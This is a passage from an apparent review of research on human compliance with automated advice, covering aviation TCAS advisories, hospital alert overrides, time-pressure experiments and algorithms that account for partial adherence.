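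Rosbach and colleagues also describe a study in which psychologists who rated their own expertise more highly were more sceptical of AI suggestions that differed from their opinion. Such scepticism is useful only if the expertise is real. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports that professionals may be no better than novices at face matching, which means judging whether two photographs show the same person. Highly trained facial examiners, however, do reliably better than novices. Evaluators should therefore measure operators' accuracy without advice rather than rely on job title or years of service.

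Agreement between an expert and an advisor can also cause errors. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study in which doctors used an AI system to assess the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none revised a wrong judgement after the system confirmed it, and such cases made up two-thirds of all errors. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both leave these cases out, so evaluators should report separately how often the operator and the advisor made the same mistake.

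Experts seem to use advice well when they can recognise its errors. The clinicians in Gombolay and colleagues' labour-ward simulation rejected most poor recommendations, but a biased model influenced the clinicians who decided how to respond to mental health crises. Clinicians can easily see that it is wrong to put a patient in an occupied room, but they may not be able to detect bias from any single recommendation. Swaroop and colleagues point out that experts may also pay less attention to advice that comes after they have worked out their own answer.

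### Novices and experts supervising a robot

Expertise also affects when people step in to help a robot. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 11 novices, 11 people with intermediate experience and 5 experts watch a simulated robot explore four tunnel systems. Participants could intervene once in each system by marking a point on the map for the robot to go to. Everyone saw the same recorded run until they intervened, and the researchers then simulated what the robot would have done next.

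Novices intervened significantly earlier than intermediates and experts, often as soon as the robot stalled or came close to a wall. Experts gave the robot more time to recover and directed it away from the obstacle, while in one tunnel system novices and intermediates sent it into a narrow passage. The robot covered more ground after help from experts or intermediates than after help from novices. Novices' help made no significant difference compared with leaving the robot alone. In one scenario, the robot did better without any human help.

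Novices nevertheless rated their confidence about as high as experts did, with averages of 7.0 out of 10 for novices, 6.8 for experts and 4.2 for intermediates, but only 19 people answered this question. The differences in timing are also less certain than the reported significance levels suggest, because the analysis appears to treat 108 interventions by 27 people as independent.

Jiang and colleagues measured intervention rather than compliance because the robot made no recommendations. A supervisor who leaves a robot alone because it has reported no problem is relying on it in Meyer's narrow sense, and the novices did this less. Most participants said they would prefer the robot to ask for help. If it did, an evaluator could measure compliance with its requests. The fact that novices intervened sooner does not show that they would comply less with those requests.

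### Time pressure

Time pressure often makes people follow advice more. *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009) found that people doing a simulated drone task depended more on an automated target-detection aid when they had to hurry. This improved their performance when the aid was highly reliable and harmed it when the aid was unreliable. The pathology experts also gave advice slightly more weight under time pressure, 0.55 compared with 0.49.

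Following advice more often can be sensible when time is short. Suppose an operator is right 80% of the time when unhurried and 60% when rushed, and an advisor is right 70% of the time. If the operator can't tell which recommendations are wrong, they do best by ignoring the advice when unhurried and following it when rushed. So a higher compliance rate under time pressure doesn't prove that operators have become careless.

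The face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues shows how this can happen. 129 participants saw pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. After the faces disappeared, participants gave an answer, saw the verdict of a simulated recognition system and could then change their answer. They knew that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

| | 2 seconds | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers correct | 62.8% | 65.5% | 67.6% |
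| Final answers correct | 77.6% | 79.3% | 79.8% |
| Answers changed | 17.7% | 17.0% | 14.8% |
| Relative fall in accuracy when the system was wrong | 44% | 45% | 31% |

People changed their answers more often when they had seen the faces for less time, but their first answers were also wrong more often. By a rough estimate from the published figures, their first answers differed from the system's in about 36% of cases after 2 seconds of viewing and 32% after 10. They changed their answers in roughly half of these cases under either time limit. They may therefore have switched more often because they disagreed with the system more often, with little or no increase in their willingness to defer to it.

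People did not accept significantly more system errors under time pressure. Accuracy fell more when they had less time to view the faces, but each person saw only two errors under each time limit, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Participants also could not look at the faces again after seeing the system's verdict. Confidence made a clearer difference. People who had been guessing switched to match the system about 30% of the time, compared with 7% for those who had been certain, and these rates were similar whether the system was right or wrong.

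Swaroop and colleagues found more over-compliance under time pressure in only one of their two experiments. In the first, 159 people each worked both with and without timers. Over-compliance with advice shown at the start of a puzzle was 56% with timers and 51% without, a difference that could be due to chance. People who had worked with timers kept up a similar pace after the timers were removed. In the second experiment, 316 people worked either with or without timers throughout, and time pressure significantly increased over-compliance with advice shown at the start. Testing the same people under both conditions can therefore hide an effect of time pressure, even if the order varies.

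The timing of the advice also matters. In Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment, people under time pressure over-complied less if they had to answer before seeing the advice. In Rieger and Manzey (2020), *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, participants had 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-ray images of luggage. Time pressure made performance worse for people without an aid. It also made performance worse for people with an aid if the advice came before the inspection, but not if it came afterwards. Time pressure never improved overall performance, unlike in the drone experiment with a highly reliable aid.

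These results conflict less than they seem to, because accuracy and compliance can change in different directions. A hurried person may follow more good advice and still make more mistakes overall because their own judgement has worsened. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, people accepted or rejected advice about which uninhabited vehicle to send on a mission, and they used the advice less accurately with 12 seconds to decide than with 25. More information about the system's reasoning helped, but did not remove the harm from time pressure.

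An evaluator can learn more by recording how much people check under each time limit. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) used a task in which people uncovered parts of an X-ray image with a mouse, so the log recorded how much they had inspected before deciding. If people check less and accept more wrong advice, time pressure has weakened their oversight, but they may be working efficiently if the extra advice they accept is all correct.

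### Workload and the control room

A heavy workload can also reduce compliance. Accepting a face-matching verdict takes no extra work, but responding to an alarm usually means interrupting something else. Busy operators may also miss advice, as the drone supervisors in Barr and colleagues' study did. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another purpose. Pressure is therefore more likely to increase compliance when following the advice saves effort, and to reduce it when doing so adds a task.

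*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* suggests that busy operators may also stop tracking an advisor's performance and fall back on earlier judgements. They might then keep following an advisor that has become less reliable, or keep ignoring one that has improved. The paper's experiment could not test this idea because participants had only one task.

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025, *Managing the unexpected*) looked for signs of trouble in the logs of a simulated control room. Ninety-two people, mostly chemical engineering students, handled three faults at a formaldehyde plant, the hardest of which set off a flood of alarms. One group had the basic alarm system. The other three had a system that filtered out less important alarms. Of these three, one had paper procedures, one had on-screen procedures, and one had on-screen procedures and an AI system that detected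 faults early and recommended steps to fix them.

The researchers used the logs to predict whether each person would bring the fault under control. Their best model was right 89.5% of the time, compared with about 72% for predicting success every time. The most useful predictors were the number of alarms and which fault the person faced. The numbers of alarms acknowledged and plant displays opened helped less. How quickly people took their first action did not help, so an evaluator should not treat a fast reaction as a sign of a correct response.

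Wrong actions set off more alarms, so a high alarm count may be a result of failure as well as a cause. Operators can also acknowledge an alarm without acting on it, and Amazu and colleagues suggest that someone who acknowledges many alarms may not have recognised the critical one. Higher reported workload also predicted failure, but people may have reported it because things were going badly. Training and familiarity did not predict failure.

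For the two easier faults, people with AI support recovered faster and performed better overall than those with only on-screen procedures. The AI system made little measurable difference for the hardest fault. The researchers conclude that filtered alarms and paper procedures worked best for that fault, but their two statistical models gave conflicting results.

| Estimated chance of success with the hardest fault | Basic alarms | Filtered alarms, paper procedures | Filtered alarms, on-screen procedures | Filtered alarms, on-screen procedures and AI |
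|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
| Logistic regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

Each group had only 21 to 23 people in the analysis. Filtering alarms significantly reduced failures with the hardest fault, but neither on-screen procedures nor AI support made a further significant difference. The study did not report how often people followed the AI system's recommendations, so it is unclear whether the system helped so little in the alarm flood because people ignored its advice, they had no time to carry it out, or the advice was not good enough.

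### When the crowd goes the other way

Other people's behaviour can outweigh an advisor's recommendation. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, tested this in a virtual office. A robot first led each participant to a meeting room by an obviously inefficient route that included a figure of eight around some cubicles. When an emergency then began, a crowd of animated characters ran left, while the robot directed the participant to an equally close exit on the right.

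When the robot gave no message, 78% of participants followed the crowd and 12% followed the robot. The researchers then tried four messages, each on about 60 people. All four messages began "Excuse me, would you like to follow me", and three added a reason.

| Reason given | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| No message | 12% |
| Message without a reason | 22% |
| "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |
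| "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |

The message about the closest exit led significantly more people to follow the robot than no message or a message without a reason. With it, nearly as many people followed the robot as followed the crowd. The results do not establish the researchers' claim that even uninformative explanations increase following. "Because I am a robot" did not lead significantly more people to follow the robot than silence did, and it was only 3 percentage points ahead of the same request without a reason. The figures for silence also come from an earlier experiment in the same virtual office, so the researchers did not randomly assign people to silence or a message.

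In another experiment, a message several sentences long persuaded no more people than the short one about the closest exit, and people who received it took about 7 seconds longer to get out. A longer explanation can therefore be harmful in an emergency even if all of it is useful.

It is doubtful that the extra compliance was an improvement. The robot said it knew the closest exit, which gave people a reason to prefer its route, but the two exits were equally far away. Participants had also just seen the robot get lost on the way to the meeting room, so it was reasonable to follow a crowd that seemed to know where it was going. Because neither exit was better, the experiment cannot show whether a message helps people choose well between a robot and a crowd.

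People's reports also differed from their actions. Across the four messages, 47% said they chose to use the robot's guidance, but only about 31% ended up in the corridor leading to its exit. Some may have intended to follow the robot and then lost their way or changed their minds.

### Accountability for the outcome

Operators might also respond differently to advice if they expect to be held responsible for the result. They could follow bad advice because they fear blame for overruling a machine, or check advice more carefully because they must justify every decision. Direct evidence is scarce. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* suggests that assigning responsibility differently could increase or reduce reliance on an aid, but only as an idea for future research. An evaluator could test this by telling a random half of operators that they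 will have to explain their decisions afterwards, then comparing how the two halves respond to correct and wrong recommendations.

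## What records from cockpits and hospitals show

Pilots and doctors are responsible for real outcomes, and both regularly receive automated recommendations that leave a record. These records cover many more decisions made under real pressure than an experiment can, but they lack an experiment's controls.

### The collision-avoidance system

Airliners carry TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), which queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates how soon and how closely they will pass. It first gives a traffic alert to help pilots spot the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, a spoken and displayed instruction such as "Climb, climb" or "Level off, level off". According to the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2012), these advisories come 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach and are designed to produce a vertical gap of 300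 to 700 feet. If both aircraft receive advisories, their systems coordinate so that one goes up and the other down.

Pilots should begin to respond to a first advisory within 5 seconds, with a vertical acceleration of a quarter of gravity. A climb or descend advisory normally requires a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute, and a level-off advisory requires zero. If the advisory changes, pilots have 2.5 seconds to react.

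### The Überlingen collision

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were converging over Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Moments later, the Tupolev's TCAS issued a command to climb, and the Boeing's issued a command to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided, killing all 71 people on board.

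The collision happened because one crew followed the person and the other followed the machine. Either plan might have worked if both crews had followed it. A pilot deciding whether to comply therefore has to consider what the other pilot will do, as well as whether the advice seems right.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) later clarified that an advisory takes priority over a controller's instruction. According to EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017), pilots must follow an advisory immediately unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and must never manoeuvre against it. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or nearby ground still take priority over an advisory.

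Other crews had the same problem. FAA's *TCAS Transition Program (TTP) Industry Alert Bulletin* (2002), issued six weeks after the collision, warned of several recent improper responses and cited a near-collision in Japan in January 2001. Such cases continued after the rule. *TCAS RA Survey*, an article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, describes one over Switzerland in 2011. An experienced crew followed a controller's clearance to descend when the TCAS instruction was to climb, and passed another aircraft with a vertical gap of 50 feet. Investigators could not explain why the crew had followed the controller.

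### Two ways to score the same flights

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) uses radar data to measure how often pilots comply. The researchers, from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, had 12 months of recordings from the busy airspace of western and central Europe, covering more than nine million flight hours. Aircraft transmit their advisories to the ground, so the researchers could compare each one with what the aircraft did next. They examined 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds.

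They scored the responses in two ways. Method A compares the aircraft's vertical speed 8 seconds after the advisory with a fixed requirement, whatever the aircraft was doing before. Method B also considers what the aircraft could have achieved by then. It allows 5 seconds for the pilot to react, leaving 3 seconds to change speed, and a tolerance of 300 feet per minute for errors in the radar data. A quarter of gravity changes vertical speed by about 483 feet per minute every second, so for a climb advisory the pilot must exceed the lower of:

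- 1,200 feet per minute
- starting vertical speed + (3 × 483) − 300

Suppose an aircraft is descending at 2,000 feet per minute when TCAS issues a climb advisory. Method B's threshold is then −851 feet per minute, so a pilot who is still descending at 800 feet per minute after 8 seconds is counted as following the advisory, while under Method A the same pilot is counted as doing the opposite.

The report's overall results for Method B leave out some of the shorter level-off advisories, but its detailed results allow a comparison on the same 1,029 climb, descend and level-off advisories.

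| Response after 8 seconds | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 388 (38%) | 561 (55%) |
| Too weak | 247 (24%) | 318 (31%) |
| No response | Not scored separately | 94 (9%) |
| Opposite | 348 (34%) | 10 (1%) |
| Excessive | 46 (4%) | 46 (4%) |

Almost all of the opposite responses disappear when Method B is used instead of Method A. The higher figure was the one that circulated. In IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, the international federations of pilots and controllers told their members that 34% of advisories had led to a manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Most of those pilots had probably been climbing or descending fast and had not yet stopped. Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that Method A counts too many opposite responses, and *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool*, an online aid for airlines and air traffic services, grades responses by Method B.

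Some of the reclassified pilots were nevertheless slow. In one example, the aircraft took more than 20 seconds to comply. Method B is fairer to pilots who start with a high vertical speed, but it can put a pilot who reacts late in the same "too weak" category as one who reacts promptly but too gently.

The radar data also update only every 4 seconds, so an advisory may have begun up to 4 seconds before its recorded time. That error can be longer than the 3 seconds Method B allows for changing speed. It favours pilots by giving them extra time, but delays in the radar system's estimate of vertical speed can count against them. Flight recorders would give more precise data, but Michalski and Drozdowski say these are generally unavailable for commercial, legal and practical reasons.

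### What the compliance rates hide

By Method B, pilots followed 63% of level-off advisories but only 31% of advisories to climb or descend. TCAS usually issues a level-off advisory when an aircraft is rapidly approaching its assigned altitude and another aircraft is at the next level, 1,000 feet away. The crew or the autopilot was about to level off anyway, so the rate of leveling off must be high even without an advisory. The higher compliance rate therefore doesn't show that pilots take level-off advisories more seriously, and many of these advisories probably prevented nothing.

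Advisories to climb or descend are a better test when the aircraft is flying level, because compliance then requires a clear change. There were only 38 such cases. Two pilots followed the advisory fully, 11 responded weakly, 24 did not respond and one did the opposite. Observing crews for longer did not reveal late responses. Of the 35 crews who had not responded to a climb advisory after 8 seconds, 22 still had the advisory after 12 seconds, and none of those 22 had begun to comply.

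Compliance with level-off advisories rises substantially with more time. This is the main reason the overall rate under Method A rises from 38% at 8 seconds to 55% at 12 seconds, although the 12-second figure covers only advisories that lasted that long.

Evaluators can also measure compliance over the whole advisory instead of at a single moment. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, report that pilots complied for 96.6% of an advisory's duration on average but complied fully in only 68% of runs. Compliance therefore looks very different depending on which figure is reported. A training programme was effective, while changes to the traffic display made no significant difference. Automating the response increased full compliance, but it greatly reduced the share of time in compliance when the advisory was to climb through the other aircraft's altitude.

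Other radar analyses have found higher rates for climb and descend advisories. One found compliance of 41% for climbs and 59% for descents in US airspace, and another found 60% for the two combined around three busy European airports in the winter of 2007–08. The rates depend heavily on the scoring method and the mix of flights, so compliance has not necessarily worsened since.

Under Method B, airline pilots followed 59% of advisories, compared with 40% for pilots of business aircraft. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the two groups fly different aircraft on different routes, so it may not reflect their training or attitudes.

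It is even harder to tell from these records how much compliance improves safety. Michalski and Drozdowski compared the vertical gap at the closest approach in encounters where the aircraft came within 1,000 feet vertically and one nautical mile horizontally. By Method A, the gap averaged 407 feet in the four cases where pilots followed a descend advisory and 60 feet in the two where they did the opposite. For advisories to stop climbing, the average gap was smaller when pilots complied (615 feet) than when they were scored as doing the opposite (872 feet), probably because many of the pilots in the second group levelled off later, at the altitude they had been heading for.

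According to the report's summary, the gaps confirm that compliance brings safety benefits. The mechanism makes this very plausible, but the evidence here is weak because, according to the report's own conclusions, there are too few cases for statistically significant findings.

A compliance rate also leaves out flights on which TCAS could not give advice. In a 14-day sample of 122,068 airline flights, the system was in a mode that gives traffic alerts but no resolution advisories on 0.6% of flights, and it was not working at all on 1.4%. The researchers think the wrong mode was mostly a crew error, although technical faults may have caused some cases. If an operator switches an advisor off, by mistake or on purpose, the log does not record this as a refusal.

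### Pilots' reasons

Radar cannot show why a pilot did not comply, so EUROCONTROL ran a voluntary survey, published in 2017, that drew 3,800 pilots from 90 countries. Of the 1,321 who described how many advisories they had received in the previous five years, 194 had at least one that they could not follow or did not follow precisely. EUROCONTROL estimates from their answers that pilots did not follow about 11% of advisories. Earlier estimates ranged from 1%, based on a keyword search of incident reports, to 35%, based on recorded flights.

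The 11% is close to the radar study's Method B figure of 10% for advisories that led to no response or an opposite one. The match may be a coincidence, because about a third of the failures in the survey were responses that were too weak, which the 10% excludes. Pilots who climb too slowly may remember following the advisory, so a survey is likely to miss many such cases.

EUROCONTROL received 131 answers about why pilots had not complied. The table shows the most common.

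| Reason | Answers |
|---|---|
| Had the other aircraft in sight or was avoiding it visually | 59 (45%) |
| Advisory ended before the pilot could respond | 20 (15%) |
| Too close to the ground | 14 (11%) |
| Did not trust the system | 6 (5%) |
| Parallel or closely spaced runways | 6 (5%) |
| Conflicting instruction from a controller | 5 (4%) |

Most of these pilots thought they had better information or no chance to respond. Distrust was a minor reason for not complying, which supports the earlier distinction between trust and compliance.

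Under ICAO's rule, seeing the other aircraft does not justify declining a TCAS advisory, because a pilot has little chance to check in time that the visible aircraft is the one TCAS is warning about, or to judge where it is going. In the United States, pilots may decline an advisory if they have definitely identified the other aircraft and can stay safely clear of it. The same response can therefore violate ICAO's rule but be permitted in the United States.

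Refusing an advisory can also force the other crew to reverse its maneuver. In another incident from 2011, a Finnair crew kept another Boeing 757 in sight and continued descending despite an advisory to climb. The other crew had begun to descend as instructed, and TCAS then had to issue them an advisory to climb instead. This reason to comply applies only when both aircraft receive advisories, which happened in 172 of the 1,084 encounters in the radar study.

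EUROCONTROL suggests that about 38% of the refusals may have been legitimate. That figure appears to count refusals by the six pilots who said they did not trust the system as legitimate, on the assumption that their advisories were false. Without them, it would be 34%.

The survey suggests that refusals are concentrated near the ground, where pilots can often see other aircraft. Some 46% of the advisories that pilots did not follow came below 3,000 feet, compared with 13% of those they followed. In the radar data, however, pilots followed 27% of climb and descend advisories below about 10,000 feet and only 16% above 29,000 feet, as measured by Method A. Seeing the other aircraft is unlikely to explain most of the failures to comply at high altitude, so the survey has probably missed some important causes.

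Pilots who appear to disobey TCAS may have misunderstood it. An older version used the phrase "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", and some pilots increased their vertical speed when they should have reduced it. Radar would have recorded them as doing the opposite of the instruction, although they were trying to follow it. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018), the next version replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off" to reduce such errors.

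Fear of blame may also affect compliance. In a circular quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, the FAA lists "fear of later FAA scrutiny" among the reasons crews may hesitate to leave their assigned altitude. It also warns that a crew that does not respond effectively takes on responsibility itself. Pilots may therefore expect blame for either choice, so a clear rule about which one the regulator will defend should help.

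### When doctors override alerts

Hospital software checks drug orders and warns of problems such as allergies, duplicate prescriptions and dangerous combinations. The doctor can change the order or override the alert, often by picking a reason from a list. The override rate is the share of alerts that doctors override, so it equals 100% minus the compliance rate.

Override rates are usually high. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly et al., 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found rates from 46% to 96%. The share of overrides that experts judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. Some of this variation comes from the type of alert. *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji et al., 2018) found that about 60% of overrides were appropriate overall, but the figure was 98% for duplicate-drug alerts and 2% for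 alerts that recommended a different drug because of poor kidney function.

A hospital could lower its override rate by switching off the duplicate-drug alerts, without any doctor making a better decision. It could also lower the rate by pressing doctors to accept more alerts, which might deprive some patients of drugs they need.

Even with expert review, the usual figures can mislead. Suppose two hospitals each log 1,000 alerts, and experts review all of them.

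| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 60 | 600 |
| Alerts overridden | 950 (95%) | 500 (50%) |
| Overrides judged appropriate | 930 of 950 (98%) | 300 of 500 (60%) |
| Correct alerts overridden | 20 of 60 (33%) | 200 of 600 (33%) |
| Wrong alerts accepted | 10 of 940 (1%) | 100 of 400 (25%) |

Doctors at both hospitals ignore a third of the correct alerts, even though Hospital A has a higher override rate and Hospital B has a lower share of appropriate overrides. The share of appropriate overrides is high at Hospital A because nearly all its alerts are wrong. To find the under-compliance rate, an evaluator has to divide the number of correct alerts that doctors ignored by the number of all correct alerts, including those that doctors accepted.

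Experts who review only overrides cannot calculate this rate. They also miss over-compliance, such as the 100 wrong alerts that doctors at Hospital B accepted. A review should therefore sample both accepted and overridden alerts, preferably without telling the experts which are which. It should also record how much harm each mistake could have done, since 20 ignored warnings of a fatal reaction may be worse than 200 of a mild one.

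Override logs can misrepresent how a doctor responded to a warning. A doctor who is warned that two drugs together may raise a patient's potassium might prescribe both and order regular blood tests. The log shows an override, even though the doctor acted on the warning. Another doctor might order no tests but select "will monitor" because it is the first reason on the list. An evaluator can distinguish the two by checking the patient's record for the tests.

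An override rate is even less suitable for deterioration alerts, which warn staff that a patient on a ward may be getting worse. A nurse may dismiss the alert and go to the bedside, or acknowledge it and do nothing. Evaluators need to check whether staff visited the patient, took new measurements or called a doctor within a set time. Staff may also have begun treatment before the alert, just as air traffic controllers had often acted before theirs.

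### What each record can reveal

| | Radar tracks | Pilot survey | Hospital alert log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Vertical speed, every 4 seconds | What pilots remember and choose to report | Whether the doctor overrode the alert |
| Reasons | None | Chosen from a list, up to five years later | Chosen from a list at the time, if the software asks |
| Whether the advice was right | Hard to tell, even from how closely the aircraft passed | The pilot's own opinion | Expert review of the patient's record |
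| No-advice baseline | None | None | None, unless some staff do not see the alerts |

Hospitals can fill the last gap fairly easily for low-risk alerts by having the software generate every alert but show it to only a random half of doctors.

Withholding collision warnings at random would be unethical, but aviation records may offer a substitute for such an experiment. The radar study began with more than a million encounters between aircraft, most of them not close enough to trigger an advisory. An evaluator could select aircraft that approached their assigned altitude almost fast enough to trigger one, and measure how many slowed down within the same 8 seconds. Comparing them with aircraft that only just triggered an advisory would give a rough estimate of the advisory's effect.

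## Using a measured compliance rate to decide what to recommend

A designer can use the measured compliance rate to choose what the advisor recommends. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, point out that most advisors look for the best action assuming the operator will carry it out. If operators follow only some of the advice, a different recommendation may lead to a better result.

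Their model treats the operator's task as a Markov decision process, a series of situations with a choice of actions in each. Each action earns a reward and affects which situation comes next. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation. The operator follows the recommended policy with probability *θ*, the adherence level, and otherwise acts from habit. What the operator actually does is therefore a mixture:

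actual policy = *θ* × recommended policy + (1 − *θ*) × habitual policy

### When the best action is poor advice

Suppose a drone can recommend either of two routes to a searcher. The short route crosses a damaged floor and is worth 10 points if the searcher also follows the next instruction, to keep close to the wall. Searchers who ignore that instruction walk across the middle out of habit and lose 10 points. The long route is worth 5 points whatever the searcher does next.

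The short route is best for someone who follows every instruction. On average, it is worth:

10*θ* − 10(1 − *θ*) = 20*θ* − 10

The short route is worth more than 5 points only if *θ* exceeds 0.75. At a *θ* of 0.6 it is worth 2 points, so the drone should recommend the long route.

Recommending the short route could even be worse than giving no advice. If searchers take the long route by habit, they earn 5 points without the drone. If the drone recommends the short route and *θ* is 0.6, 60% of them take that route and average 2 points, while the other 40% still earn 5. The average falls to 3.2, a loss that can't be detected from the compliance rate alone.

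The harm arises because the advice leads people into a situation where their habits are dangerous. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give the example of a new treatment that a doctor is not used to prescribing. They prove that for any *θ* between 0 and 1, there are tasks in which ignoring partial compliance makes the result worse than habit alone by an arbitrarily large margin. Advice that accounts for *θ* cannot do worse than habit in their model, because the advisor can always recommend the habitual action.

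The loss from ignoring *θ* depends on the operator's habit. In their simulation of machine maintenance, the loss was up to 13% of the achievable return if the habit was never to repair the machine, but only up to 4% if the habit was to repair it after a breakdown. In a simulated drug-dosing problem, the loss was up to 6.5% for a habit of giving low doses and close to zero for a habit of giving high ones.

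If each decision is independent of the others, as when a doctor treats a series of unrelated patients, *θ* doesn't change which action is best to recommend, because a lower *θ* reduces the benefit of every recommendation in the same proportion. A designer of drug alerts may therefore need this model less than a designer of search routes does.

### A compliance rate is not *θ*

In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model, *θ* is the effect of advice given by the earlier formula, (*c* − *b*) / (1 − *b*), rather than the compliance rate, *c*. Here, *b* is the no-advice baseline.

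Suppose 80% of searchers follow a drone's instructions, but half of all searchers would have done the same thing without it. *θ* is then 60%. On the damaged floor, where nobody keeps to the wall by habit, the designer should expect 60% to follow the instruction. The short route is therefore worth 2 points, compared with 6 at the raw compliance rate of 80%.

If half of searchers kept to the wall by habit, 80% would cross safely at a *θ* of 60%, and the short route would be the better recommendation. A designer therefore needs to know what operators do by habit in each situation as well as how often they follow advice.

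### Learning *θ* from behaviour

In *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations*, Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos (2023) estimate *θ* while the advisor is in use, as the running share of recommendations the operator has followed. If an operator has followed 6 of 10 recommendations and follows the next, the estimate rises from 60% to 64% (7 of 11).

Q-learning is a trial-and-error method that keeps a score for each action in each situation. After each attempt, it moves the score towards the reward received plus the value of the next situation. Ordinary Q-learning calculates that value by assuming the best action will follow. Faros and colleagues' version instead weights the best action by *θ* and the habitual action by 1 − *θ*, much as in the calculation for the damaged floor.

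The method assumes that *θ* is constant and that the operator has one known habitual action in each situation. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet note that even when these assumptions hold, an evaluator cannot tell compliance from habit in a log if the recommended and habitual actions are the same. The evaluator should leave those cases out of the running share, or the estimate of *θ* will be too high.

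The estimate can also be too imprecise to settle which route to recommend. If operators follow 16 of 20 instructions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. Even if they follow 80 of 100, it could be anywhere from about 71% to 87%. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that a designer who wants the best worst-case result should plan for the lowest plausible *θ*, which in both cases means recommending the long route.

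Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, do the opposite while their algorithm is learning. It estimates a separate *θ* for each piece of advice in each situation, starting them all at 1 and lowering them as refusals accumulate, so it tries advice that would be valuable if people followed it. But if the true *θ* on the damaged floor is 0.6, each searcher who crosses does 3 points worse on average than on the long route, and it could take dozens of crossings to bring the estimate below 0.75. Designers should run this kind of learning in a simulator, although people may comply less there than in a real emergency, as the evacuation experiments suggest.

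Chen and colleagues also define *θ* differently, as the total chance that the operator takes the recommended action, which is an ordinary compliance rate. Using it in Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's formula would double-count people who act from habit.

### Advising only when it is likely to help

Chen and colleagues' advisor can also withhold a recommendation and leave the operator to act from habit. The designer sets a penalty, *β*, for each recommendation, and the advisor makes one only if the expected improvement in the result is at least *β*. Suppose searchers take the long route by habit and *θ* is 0.9. Recommending the short route raises the average from 5 points to 7.7, a gain of 2.7, so an advisor with a *β* of 3 would make no recommendation. The designer can instead limit the number of recommendations.

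The researchers tested this in a simple video game with two kinds of simulated players, one that chased stars and one that avoided walls. With a small penalty, the advisor gave the star-chasers advice almost only where there were walls, and gave the wall-avoiders little advice in the part that was nearly all walls. Simulated players follow advice at whatever rate the researchers choose, so the test shows that the algorithm works as intended but not how people would respond.

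*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) tested selective advice on 1,096 online workers. Each worker estimated how likely each of 50 criminal defendants was to break the terms of their pretrial release. In most groups, workers made their own estimate first and could revise it if they were then shown an algorithm's estimate. Noti and Chen had trained a model on 6,250 estimates from an earlier experiment to predict when the algorithm would be closer to the truth than the worker. One group saw the algorithm's estimate only when the model predicted this, which was in 37% of cases.

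In the table, the score is 1 minus the squared error, so 1 is perfect. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80. A miss is a defendant who broke the terms but whose risk the worker estimated at 30% or less, and a false alarm is a defendant who kept the terms but whose risk the worker estimated at more than 30%.

| When advice appeared | Score | Advice accepted exactly | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
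| Never | 0.719 | – | 36% | 53% |
| Always | 0.770 | 31% | 42% | 38% |
| At random | 0.755 | 68% | 44% | 39% |
| When the model predicted it would help | 0.781 | 74% | 51% | 23% |
| Only when it really was more accurate | 0.825 | 72% | 38% | 20% |

Workers with selective advice scored significantly higher than those who always saw the algorithm's estimate, but the improvement was small, about a fifth of the gain from constant advice over no advice. The last row shows how much scores could improve if advice were better timed, though it requires knowing the outcome in advance.

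Selective advice also led to more misses. About a third of the defendants broke their terms, so for every 1,000 defendants, selective advice would produce roughly 31 more misses and 102 fewer false alarms than constant advice. At this cut-off, constant advice would be the better choice if a miss were more than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. Misses are that much worse in many safety tasks, so a designer should train the timing model to account for how bad each kind of mistake is, instead of training it on accuracy alone.

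Workers accepted advice far more often when they did not always get it. Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect. Among workers who received advice at random, those who got less of it accepted a larger share, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Workers may also have taken the appearance of advice as a sign that their own estimate was wrong. The Minecraft players described earlier followed a similar share of messages whether they received about 26 per game or 7, so designers can't count on scarcity to raise compliance.

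Constant advice had another disadvantage. The algorithm never estimated a risk of zero, and workers who always saw its estimates almost stopped giving estimates of zero too. Workers without advice estimated zero in 10.5% of cases, and were more accurate in those cases than on average. Workers with selective advice continued to give estimates of zero.

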